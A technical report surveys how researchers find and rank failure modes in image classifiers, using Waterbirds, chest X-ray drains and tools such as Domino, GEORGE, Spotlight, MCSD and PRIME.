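# Finding and ranking the failure modes of vision models

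## What a failure mode is and how one is searched for

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on pictures whose labels they know, then judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. A classifier with high accuracy can still do badly on one kind of picture, such as faces with darker skin or X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built tools that search a model's mistakes for these kinds of pictures, so that people can examine them and repair the model or its training data.

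### Waterbirds

The usual test case for these tools is Waterbirds, a dataset with a deliberate flaw. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) took bird photographs from an existing collection, cut out each bird and pasted it on a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The flaw is that 95% of the training birds in each class are on the matching background and 5% on the other.

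*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that groups errors by nameable attributes, reports the counts below. It also reports an ordinary network's accuracy on pictures held out from training and sampled in the same lopsided proportions.

| Kind of picture | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,722 | 99.4% |
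| Landbirds on water | 184 | 155 | 83.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 44 | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 775 | 96.1% |

Nothing in the training procedure favours the bird over the background. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its average error, and a rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (95%) correctly. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, which means that it holds in the training data but the background does not define the label.

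Recent theory offers a partial explanation of why the network learns the background first and keeps relying on it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse simplified networks in which the remaining error along any one pattern in the data shrinks over training time *t* as e^(−ηλt). Here η is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, and λ is larger for patterns that more of the training pictures share. These networks therefore learn common patterns first, and those patterns also weigh more in the finished network. Lim and colleagues mapped which pixels each pattern depended on in a small network trained on Waterbirds, and found that the patterns with the largest λ depended on the background.

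LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a harsher result for a two-layer network on artificial data. The true label depends on whether two of the input's numbers differ, while a third number agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns to rely on the third number exponentially fast. Once it confidently labels the examples where that number agrees with the label, they produce little further error to learn from, and learning of the true rule stays suppressed. As the inputs grow longer, accuracy tends to 100% on these examples and to zero on the exceptions. The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare. With a constant share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar see preliminary signs that the network eventually learns the true rule.

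Waterbirds, with its steady 5% of exceptions, looks like this milder case. Sagawa and colleagues found that after one pass through the training set, a standard network had an average accuracy of 93.8%, but only 6.7% on its worst kind of picture. After 300 passes, these figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised many of its exceptions without learning what they had in common. The search tools normally work on held-out pictures because there may be no mistakes left to find in the training set.

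The average hides the problem because the exceptions are few. In the held-out set of Konforti and colleagues, the four accuracies combine to about 97.7%. Waterbirds on land make up only 44 of the 3,696 pictures, so a network that got all of them wrong would lose less than one further point. Looking through the mistakes by hand is also of limited help, because more than half of the roughly 83 mistakes implied by the accuracies are birds on their usual background.

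### Groups, clusters and failure modes

In this report, a *group* is all the images that fit a description in words, whether the model gets them right or wrong. For example, "waterbirds on land" is a group with 44 held-out members. A *cluster* is a set of images that an algorithm puts together. A *failure mode* is a group on which the model does markedly worse than on comparable images. Many papers call a failure mode an error slice or a blindspot. Some use "slice" for the group and others use it for the cluster, which has caused much confusion.

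The difference matters because the tools look for errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, imagine a model that correctly labels 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A tool may return a cluster containing only the other 10%, and anyone who looks at it may conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

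A more misleading case can arise on Waterbirds, where the network above mislabels about 16 landbirds on land. An algorithm could put them in one cluster, and the description "landbirds in a forest" would fit every image in it. But the network is 99.4% accurate on the group that this description picks out, the highest accuracy of the four groups, so the description doesn't identify a failure mode even though every image in the cluster is an error.

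Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper whose tool clusters errors in an embedding space (explained below), state the condition formally. A model *h* has degraded performance on a group if

E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε.

X is an image and Y is its true label. S is 1 for members of the group and 0 for all other images, and ℓ is a score, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. With that score, the left side is the accuracy inside the group, and the right side is the accuracy on all other images minus a margin ε that depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a margin of ten points in their experiments. By that standard, waterbirds on land are a failure mode (75.0% against about 98.0% for the rest), and so are landbirds on water (83.2% against 98.4%). Waterbirds on water are not, because their accuracy is only two points lower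 than the rest.

Other reasonable definitions give somewhat different answers. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, subtract the group's accuracy from the average accuracy on all images of the same class and check whether the gap exceeds a threshold τ. Average accuracy on waterbirds is 95.0%, so the gap for waterbirds on land is just under 20 points. A threshold of 20 points, which the paper uses as an illustration, would narrowly exclude the best-known failure mode in the field. The group has 44 images, so a single image changes its accuracy by more than two points, and a result this close to the threshold means little.

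A search for failure modes takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, and returns a set of functions that each decide whether an image belongs to a particular cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues count a search as successful if, for every true failure mode, more than a chosen share β of the images in at least one returned cluster belong to that failure mode. This criterion tests only purity, so a cluster that contains just a small part of the failure mode can pass. This is another reason not to treat a cluster as the whole failure mode.

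The input doesn't include the attributes that define the failure modes. If someone had recorded the background of every picture, a table like the one above would be enough to find them. Plumb and colleagues point out that such records are much scarcer in practice than in research datasets, and that a developer has to foresee the failure to collect the right ones.

Eyuboglu and colleagues require a tool to return images on which the model underperforms and which are coherent, meaning that they share something a person can put into words. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting both at once is difficult. A random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but usually nothing in common, while "photographs taken indoors" is a coherent group on which the model may perform well.

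These definitions apply to whole pictures. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to individual objects within a picture, for models that locate or outline objects.

### Three common causes

From a survey of published cases, Eyuboglu and colleagues distil three usual reasons for a failure mode.

One cause of failure is rarity. A subgroup that seldom occurs in the training set contributes little to the average error, so training may never correct the model's mistakes on it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases.

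Another is a spurious correlation. The failure modes are then the groups in which the attribute and the label don't match, and they tend to come in pairs. Dermatologists often mark suspicious spots with a surgical pen, so a melanoma detector may come to rely on the ink. Such a detector is likely to miss melanomas without ink and flag harmless spots with it.

The remaining cause is wrong labels concentrated in one subgroup, for instance because annotators from one country labelled the street signs of another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". A model trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 on that subgroup, against 0.91 overall. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

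The causes can overlap. Waterbirds on land go against a correlation and are also rare, making up 5% of the waterbirds in training. The list is also incomplete. The hip model caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues count faint visual signs as a separate cause.

### The chest-drain case

The best-known medical example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

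The overall figure looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. Those patients were being treated and were at much lower risk. The classifier was weakest on untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill. A simple clustering algorithm run on the network's internal numbers recovered part of what the radiologist had seen. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in its high-error cluster and 84% of those in its low-error cluster. The same method separated almost nothing on the bone and joint X-rays.

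Newer models show the pattern less consistently. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to match X-rays with radiology reports. On a measure suited to rare diseases, five did better on X-rays with drains than on those without, and the sixth, CXR-CLIP, was a weak classifier throughout. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, one of the six, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without.

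Part of the shrinkage may come from the comparison. Pedersen and colleagues split both the healthy and the sick images by whether they contained a drain, and when every image contains a drain, a model can't use the drain to tell sick from healthy. The drain labels are also unreliable, which makes the measured gap between groups less trustworthy. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images that an automatic labeller had marked as free of drains and found a drain in three. They labelled drains in 63% of the collapsed lungs in the test set, while Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled them in 80%.

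### Embeddings and the steps of a search

A tool that has no labels for background or drains needs another way to tell which pictures are alike, and most tools use a neural network. A network passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. Training shapes these numbers until some of them respond to things that help with the task, such as a stretch of ripples or the curve of a beak. These are called learned features, and they need not match any word. The list of numbers that a late layer produces for a picture is its *embedding*. It works like a set of coordinates, so pictures that the network treats as similar lie close together. In a network that relies on the background, a gull in a forest will tend to lie nearer to a woodpecker in a forest than to a gull at sea.

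This makes embeddings useful for finding failure modes, but clustering them may miss some. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a scanner took the image. The embeddings may then no longer show that variation, even if it causes errors.

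It is unclear how much information is lost in an embedding. Sourget and colleagues saw no trace of patients' sex or age when they reduced the embeddings of their six models to two dimensions. However, a small network trained on the same embeddings predicted sex with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97 and age with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.84. An embedding can contain an attribute without grouping images by it, and a clustering algorithm will then probably miss that attribute.

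In a full search, a tool first groups the errors, for instance by gathering missed waterbirds whose embeddings lie close together. Then a person or a language model describes what the images share, such as "waterbirds in a forest". Some tools reverse this order and start from a list of nameable attributes. The next step is to check the description against the whole group it covers, using new pictures that fit it, whether the model gets them right or wrong. This check shows that the landbirds in a forest are a false alarm.

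Ranking comes next, because a tool can return more clusters than anyone has time to study, and Konforti and colleagues note that some of them reflect noise. The last step, scoring, measures whether the tool found the failure modes that were there. This requires knowing them in advance, so scoring relies on datasets like Waterbirds, which was built to cause two specific failure modes. A network trained on Waterbirds can have others, however, so a cluster that matches neither may be the tool's mistake or a real failure mode that wasn't planted.

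## Clustering errors in an embedding space

Most tools that start by grouping errors embed each held-out image and then look for regions of the embedding space where the classifier often goes wrong. The best-known example is Domino (Eyuboglu et al.), which needs only the images, their true labels and the classifier's predictions. It therefore also works on a classifier whose internals are inaccessible, such as one behind a commercial API.

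### How Domino works

Domino begins by passing every image through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one part for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its text together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so a photograph of a gull on a beach ends up near the text "a gull on a beach". If the embeddings contain more than 256 numbers, Domino compresses them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

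The next step fits a mixture model, a statistical model that treats each image as coming from one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster has its own share of the images, its own bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, its own frequencies of true labels and its own frequencies of predictions. The fit looks for the settings that maximise the log-likelihood

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

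Here *i* indexes the images and *j* the clusters. P(j) is cluster *j*'s share of the images, zᵢ is image *i*'s embedding, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each image belongs to each cluster and resetting every cluster's centre, spread and frequencies to match its likely members.

Without the last two factors, this would be ordinary clustering by appearance. The weight γ controls how much the labels and predictions count. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a simpler approach often misses failure modes. That approach adds the classifier's loss on each image (a number that grows with the size of the mistake) to the embedding as one more coordinate. They suspect the many other coordinates outweigh the loss.

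The parameter γ controls how much an image's prediction counts relative to its embedding. Suppose the prediction is nine times as probable under cluster A as under cluster B, but the embedding fits B better. If the two centres lie half a standard deviation apart in each of the 128 dimensions, each dimension favours B only slightly, but together they favour it by a factor of about e¹⁶, or 9 million, for a typical image. With γ = 1, the embedding outweighs the prediction. With γ = 10, the value in Domino's experiments, the factor of 9 becomes 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, and the prediction outweighs the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the clusters seem incoherent and to raise it when the classifier does well on them.

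On Waterbirds, the network from the table above mislabels about 41 held-out waterbirds, roughly 11 on land and 30 on water. With γ = 0, the waterbirds in forests would probably be clustered with the thousands of landbirds in forests. With a very high γ, nearly all the images in each cluster would share the same true label and prediction. The 11 mislabeled waterbirds on land would then be in a different cluster from the 33 that the network gets right, so a cluster could show only the failing part of a group.

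The mixture also covers images that the classifier labels correctly, so many of its clusters are of no interest. Domino fits 25 clusters and compares the frequencies of true labels, p, and predicted labels, p̂, within each one. It returns the clusters with the largest total difference, Σ|p̂ − p|. A cluster of waterbirds that the network always classifies as landbirds gets the maximum score of 2, while the whole group of waterbirds on land, which the network classifies with 75% accuracy, would get 0.5.

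This score is 0 for a cluster with equal numbers of misclassified waterbirds and misclassified landbirds, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out, even if every image in the cluster is misclassified. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each cluster from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table of true labels against predicted labels.

Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The result represents how these images differ from the rest of their class. From thousands of phrases, Domino returns the one whose embedding is closest to this result. For the mislabelled waterbirds on land, the subtraction should remove most of what makes them birds and leave something close to "forest". Without it, the closest phrase might just be "bird".

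The phrases come from a list that someone has to prepare. For portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote about thirty templates with blanks, had a language model fill them in and kept 10,000 results. For general photographs, they used the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. The name of the planted failure mode, or a synonym, ranked first in 35% to 41% of their tests on photographs, depending on the cause of the failure.

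When the failure came from a spurious correlation, sorting the images into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model. If a classifier relies heavily on an attribute, most errors of one type share that attribute, so clustering has little left to separate. Sorting this way would do worse on Waterbirds in its natural proportions, where only about 11 of the 41 mislabelled waterbirds are on land.

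### What other tools change

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, an earlier tool that clusters the images of each class separately, using the classifier's own activations as embeddings. It first reduces the activations to fewer dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters even when well separated, and small clusters are frequently the rare groups on which a model fails. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than the best overall fit would give, then filters out the extra ones that look spurious.

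The clusters can be large and impure. On the Waterbirds training set, GEORGE reliably produced a cluster containing at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but those images could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. At those lower bounds, a cluster of about 270 images would contain 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Sohoni and colleagues wanted the clusters mainly for retraining the classifier, which raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.3% to 76.2%. A person looking through such a cluster would have a harder time finding the pattern.

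GEORGE gave a more useful result on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the photographs of harmless lesions included a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also split the harmless lesions without a patch into two clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with less than 7% in any other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the lesions that had needed a biopsy, a weakness that the dataset's basic labels didn't show.

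Spotlight, by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, drops the idea of dividing up all the data. It searches for one ball-shaped region of the embedding space with a high average loss. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre of the region and τ sets how narrow it is. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on image *i*, while keeping the total weight Σkᵢ above a minimum S. Without the minimum, the region could shrink onto the single worst image. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

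On a classifier that predicted gender from faces, the first three regions Spotlight found contained mostly side views, young children, and faces that were shadowed or obscured. The images in GEORGE's clusters for the same classifier had little in common beyond their label. Both descriptions are d'Eon and colleagues' own interpretations of the images, so they are weaker evidence than a test with known answers. Spotlight can also group errors from several classes together, which GEORGE cannot. However, the loss alone doesn't distinguish between opposite mistakes, such as a missed waterbird and a false alarm.

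PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced in 2022, offers a simple way to keep the embedding's many dimensions from drowning out the error signal. It compresses the classifier's activations for one class to a two-dimensional map and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight, as a third coordinate. A standard mixture model then clusters the images using these three coordinates. Confidence has more influence on the clusters because it is combined with two other coordinates instead of hundreds. People can also look at the map, and Plumb and colleagues suggest that a person could draw the clusters by hand.

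*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) trains a linear separator for each class instead of clustering the errors. The separator is the flat boundary in CLIP's embedding space that best divides the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents the failure. Images far along it are the typical errors, and the phrases whose embeddings point the same way describe them. The separator's accuracy on held-out data also measures how consistent the failure is, because if no flat boundary predicts the errors on new images, there is probably no simple pattern to find.

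One test used a set of celebrity portraits in which a correlation between age and gender had been strengthened. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the separator flagged as errors. The gain was smaller on a real collection of chest X-rays. Among images without fluid around the lungs, 38% were taken from front to back, a view hospitals use when a patient is too ill to stand. The share was 55% among the classifier's mistakes and 60% among the flagged images, so most of the pattern was already visible in a plain count of the mistakes. The method also finds only the most prominent failure in each class, so it suits Waterbirds, which has one planted failure mode per class, but not datasets whose classes have several unrelated failures.

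*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) targets spurious correlations and can find several per class. On the Waterbirds dataset, an ordinary network learns something about both the bird and the background, which blurs the difference between typical images and exceptions. FACTS therefore trains a new network with very strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes the network towards simple rules. On Waterbirds, the simple rule is to go by the background, so the network should be confidently right about waterbirds on water and confidently wrong about waterbirds on land. FACTS tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one that, within each class, most spreads out the probabilities the network assigns to the correct label.

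It then fits a mixture model for each class, much like Domino's, to the biased network's outputs and the CLIP embeddings. This reveals correlations even when the original classifier has memorised the exceptions. But because the clusters come from a network that Yenamandra and colleagues deliberately made worse, they show where the shortcut in the data breaks down, which may not be where the original classifier fails.

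The most recent of these tools, MCSD, makes coherence part of what it optimises. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's space and look for a set of images with high loss and many links among them. Each image gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and an optimisation program maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

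where ℓᵢ is the loss on image *i*, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much links count against errors, and a cap on the total weight limits the size of the cluster. Because the links only connect neighbours, the cluster can be long or curved, while Spotlight's region is always a ball.

In a test on celebrity portraits, the classifier recognised blond hair in 76.4% of blond people, but in only 33.8% of those in the cluster that MCSD found. All the faces that Yu and colleagues show from that cluster are men's. Domino's cluster had a similar accuracy, 34.6%, but only somewhat more than half of its sample were men. Yu and colleagues also report that MCSD's clusters have more internal links than those of other tools, which is weak evidence because MCSD maximises those links.

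The better evidence comes from precision at 10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to a failure mode known in advance. MCSD beat Domino by 9 to 11 points on this measure in a public version of Domino's benchmark.

### Which embedding to use

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the choice of embedding by keeping Domino's mixture model and changing only the embeddings. On photographs, they compared CLIP with BiT (a general-purpose network trained on images alone), the activations of the classifier under study, and an untrained network. With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and the classifier's own activations scored nearly 15 points lower in precision at 10. This result casts doubt on the choice of embedding in GEORGE and Spotlight, which both rely on those activations.

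CLIP beat BiT by 9 points when Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated the classifier's predictions to control exactly where the errors fell. For photographs, the advantage of training on text therefore appeared only in this more artificial setting. Training on text is still useful in practice because it lets Domino describe its clusters in words.

The gap between the classifier's own activations and the general-purpose embeddings was much smaller for spurious correlations. A classifier that uses the background to recognise birds has to detect the background, so its activations will encode it. The activations are less likely to capture rare subgroups. For example, if a classifier learns to tell boats from cars on a training set with hardly any canoes, training does little to make it represent canoes as a distinct kind of boat, and their activations may scatter among those of other images. CLIP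 was trained on many images of canoes paired with the word "canoe", so it is more likely to keep them together. The same applies to subgroups with wrong labels, because the classifier's task does not require it to separate them.

Sohoni and colleagues give an argument that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The prediction depends only on the activations, so the classifier would be equally accurate on two groups in the same class if their activations had the same distribution. Two groups in a class with different accuracy must therefore have different distributions of activations, and the larger the accuracy gap, the more those distributions must differ.

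The argument is sound, but an embedding can encode a difference without forming clusters. The X-ray embeddings, for example, encoded patients' sex but did not cluster by it. The groups may differ only along the direction that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, which separates correct predictions from errors but not one kind of error from another.

Jain and colleagues also point out that a network can memorise its few training images of older women and give them activations quite unlike those of unseen images of older women. In their tests, this memorisation made the network's own embedding space less useful for finding its failure on this group.

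General-purpose embeddings don't always work better, though. Sohoni and colleagues tried BiT embeddings in GEORGE, but the classifier's own activations gave better results on three of their four datasets, including Waterbirds. The exception was the celebrity portraits, where BiT raised the share of blond men in the best cluster for them from 14% to 93%, although that cluster captured fewer of them overall. The portraits also fit the explanation above poorly, because blond men go against a correlation between blond hair and being a woman. Apparently a classifier can rely on an attribute enough to lose accuracy without making it prominent in its activations.

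Which method works best also depends on the kind of image. Plumb and colleagues found that Spotlight discovered more of the planted failure modes than Domino on synthetic pictures of simple shapes, but Domino discovered more on photographs. In follow-up tests, they traced part of this reversal to CLIP, which probably suits photographs better because it was trained on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to do badly on X-rays, so they trained embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. With simulated predictions, the best of these embeddings had a precision at 10 of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT.

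A developer who suspects a shortcut can reasonably start with the classifier's own activations. Developers usually don't know the cause, though, and then they have good reason to search with both kinds of embedding.

### Object detectors and X-rays with reports

In one street photograph, an object detector may draw ten correct boxes around objects and miss one car. A single embedding of the whole photograph doesn't separate the correct detections from the missed one. MCSD works with detectors because it needs only a loss for each image, but it still clusters whole images. On driving scenes, it found that a pedestrian detector did badly at night.

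*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) embeds each detection separately. It crops the box and a region twice as large around it, then joins the two embeddings. The surroundings often explain the error. In one example, a detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the larger crop shows that they were in the sidecar of a motorcycle.

VISLIX then compresses the embeddings to ten dimensions and clusters only the mistakes, meaning false alarms and missed objects. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups mistakes in dense regions and leaves isolated ones out. VISLIX adds a correct detection to a cluster if its distance to the nearest mistake there is smaller than the average distance between neighbouring mistakes in the cluster. It uses the mistakes and correct detections together to estimate precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the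 detector finds). These estimates help to judge the whole group, although they rely on the same distances that produced the cluster.

Two other models produce the descriptions. LLaVA, which can answer questions about images, describes the crops. GPT-3.5, a language model, prompts it with up to ten rounds of follow-up questions and writes an explanation of each mistake. The system then summarises the explanations for the cluster. Neither model has access to the detector's internal workings, so the stated cause of a mistake is an informed guess.

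Medical images often come with text that can help find failures. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, applied Domino's mixture model to chest X-rays and joined the embedding of each image with embeddings of its radiology report and its metadata, such as the direction of the view. They planted three kinds of failure and measured precision at 10. Their baseline, which used no clustering, was the share of all mistakes that had the planted attribute.

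| Embedding | Spurious correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline without clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The extra information helped most with the rare subgroup, but that result overstates the method's usefulness. The rare images were side views, and the metadata include the view, so a developer could find the failure by tabulating accuracy for each view. The gain on the spurious correlation, where the attribute was a medical device, was smaller (from 0.567 to 0.638) and is probably more representative.

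Wrong labels caused the most trouble. Liu and colleagues tried seven embeddings, and only three beat the baseline. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid cluster. They attribute the poor results to the mixture model's preference for large clusters, since the planted group made up only 20% of the 300 test images. Results improved when they raised the group's share to 30%. In a single trial, clustering only the misclassified images more than doubled precision at 5 in most settings, which suggests that Domino's joint modelling of labels and predictions can hurt results when data are scarce.

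Liu and colleagues describe a cluster using words that are more characteristic of its reports than of reports for correctly classified images of the same class. For the wrong labels, the planted group consisted of frontal views, and the word "portable" kept coming up. Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word fit the group, but only a reader who knows hospital practice would see why.

### Where clustering breaks

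All these tools must set the number of clusters or their maximum size, and they do it in quite different ways.

| Tool | Embedding | What fixes the number or size of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Classifier's own activations | A score for how well separated the clusters are |
| Spotlight | Classifier's own activations | A minimum size, 2% of the images for vision models |
| Domino | CLIP | 25 clusters, of which it returns the worst |
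| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own activations, on a two-dimensional map | A criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra clusters |
| Jain and colleagues | CLIP | One direction per class |
| FACTS | Biased network's outputs and CLIP | Several clusters per class |
| MCSD | CLIP | A maximum share of the images |

If there are too few clusters, separate failures merge. Plumb and colleagues tested four tools and found that merging accounted for a significant part of each tool's own failures. Domino's default of 25 clusters can also be too few when there are many classes, because ten classes already give a confusion matrix with 100 cells. Too many clusters split one failure into several, although the skin lesion example shows that a split can reveal a real difference.

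Tuning these settings requires knowing the model's true failure modes, which a developer with a new model doesn't yet know. Even in tests where the failure modes were known, no single setting was best. Plumb and colleagues compared two minimum sizes for Spotlight that did almost equally well on average, but they differed significantly in which failure modes they caught, depending on how narrowly those were defined.

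Distance in the embedding space is also an imperfect guide to which images people would group together. Yu and colleagues measured the variance of CLIP's embeddings within groups of portraits. It was 39.6 for blond men and 36.2 for all blond people, although one would expect the narrower group to contain more similar images. A rare group can be more varied than the class that contains it, and an algorithm that looks for compact clusters will tend to miss it. MCSD's neighbour links did better on this test, since every narrower group was more densely linked than the broader ones that contained it. But the links still come from CLIP's distances, so they can't separate different kinds of image that CLIP puts in the same place.

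Even when the embedding separates a failure mode, its shape can make it hard to cluster. Plumb and colleagues inspected two-dimensional maps of several large datasets and found that known failure modes often formed small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return.

The descriptions add another source of error, because they usually come from a model other than the classifier. Domino always returns the phrase with the highest score, even when the images have nothing in common or the right phrase is missing from its list of candidates. CLIP was trained on text and images from the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that its biases may affect which errors Domino finds and how it describes them. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that machine-written descriptions of clusters are often nonsensical, and in their own study, people often described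 the same cluster differently.

Even an accurate phrase describes only how the images in a cluster differ from the rest of their class in CLIP's space. Domino finds the phrase without running the classifier on any new images, so it could attach a high-scoring phrase to a false alarm such as the landbirds in a forest.

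## Naming attributes first and testing each for errors

Domino clusters images and then describes the clusters in words, while other tools start with the words. A pre-trained model first tags every held-out image with words such as "bird", "forest" and "bamboo". The tool then measures the classifier's accuracy on each group of images that share a word or combination of words. On Waterbirds, this effectively rebuilds the table of birds and backgrounds without anyone having to decide in advance that backgrounds matter.

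The images that share a word include those the classifier gets right, so they approximate a whole group. This would avoid false alarms such as "landbirds in a forest".

### How PRIME searches

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) starts with the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a network that learned from captioned images to list what a picture contains. For a photograph of a fox, it might return the tags "orange", "grass", "trees", "walking" and "zoo". PRIME handles each class separately because the same tag can help one class and hurt another, as "water" helps with waterbirds and hurts with landbirds. It pools the tags from all the images in a class and discards those that appear in too few images, with a cutoff of 50, 100 or 200, which leaves about 100 tags per class.

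PRIME then tries every combination of up to four tags. Let S be a combination, I_S the images of class *c* that have all the tags in S, A_S the classifier's accuracy on those images, and A_c its accuracy on the whole class. S describes a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

1. |I_S| ≥ s, so at least *s* images have all the tags.
2. A_S ≤ A_c − a, so accuracy is at least *a* points below the class average.
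3. A_{S∖t} ≥ A_S + bₙ for every tag *t* in S, where *n* is the number of tags in S. Dropping any one tag must give an easier set of images, by a margin of at least bₙ.

Rezaei and colleagues usually set b₂ to 10 points, b₃ to 5 and b₄ to 2.5. The third condition keeps irrelevant tags out of the descriptions. Without it, a classifier that did poorly on black apes would probably also get the descriptions "black + leaf" and "black + sky".

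Rezaei and colleagues' main example comes from Living17, a dataset of animal photographs in 17 classes. The classifier recognises 86.23% of apes, but only 41.88% of those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". The table gives its accuracy on apes they kept out of the search.

| Tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
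| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| black | 73.21% |

Dropping "hang" raises accuracy by 13.5 points, the smallest gain from dropping any of the three tags, so all three meet the 5-point requirement. But accuracy on black apes near a branch, hanging or not, is already 31.6 points below the class average, and Rezaei and colleagues also mention "black + branch" as a failure mode. PRIME's list can therefore contain several nested descriptions of what may be a single weakness.

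On all 88,400 images in Living17, with s = 30 and a = 30 points, the search took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes, of which 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four. A hundred tags allow about four million combinations per class, but PRIME can skip combinations shared by too few images. With so many combinations, some will appear to be failure modes by chance, though most of those PRIME found also appeared in unseen images.

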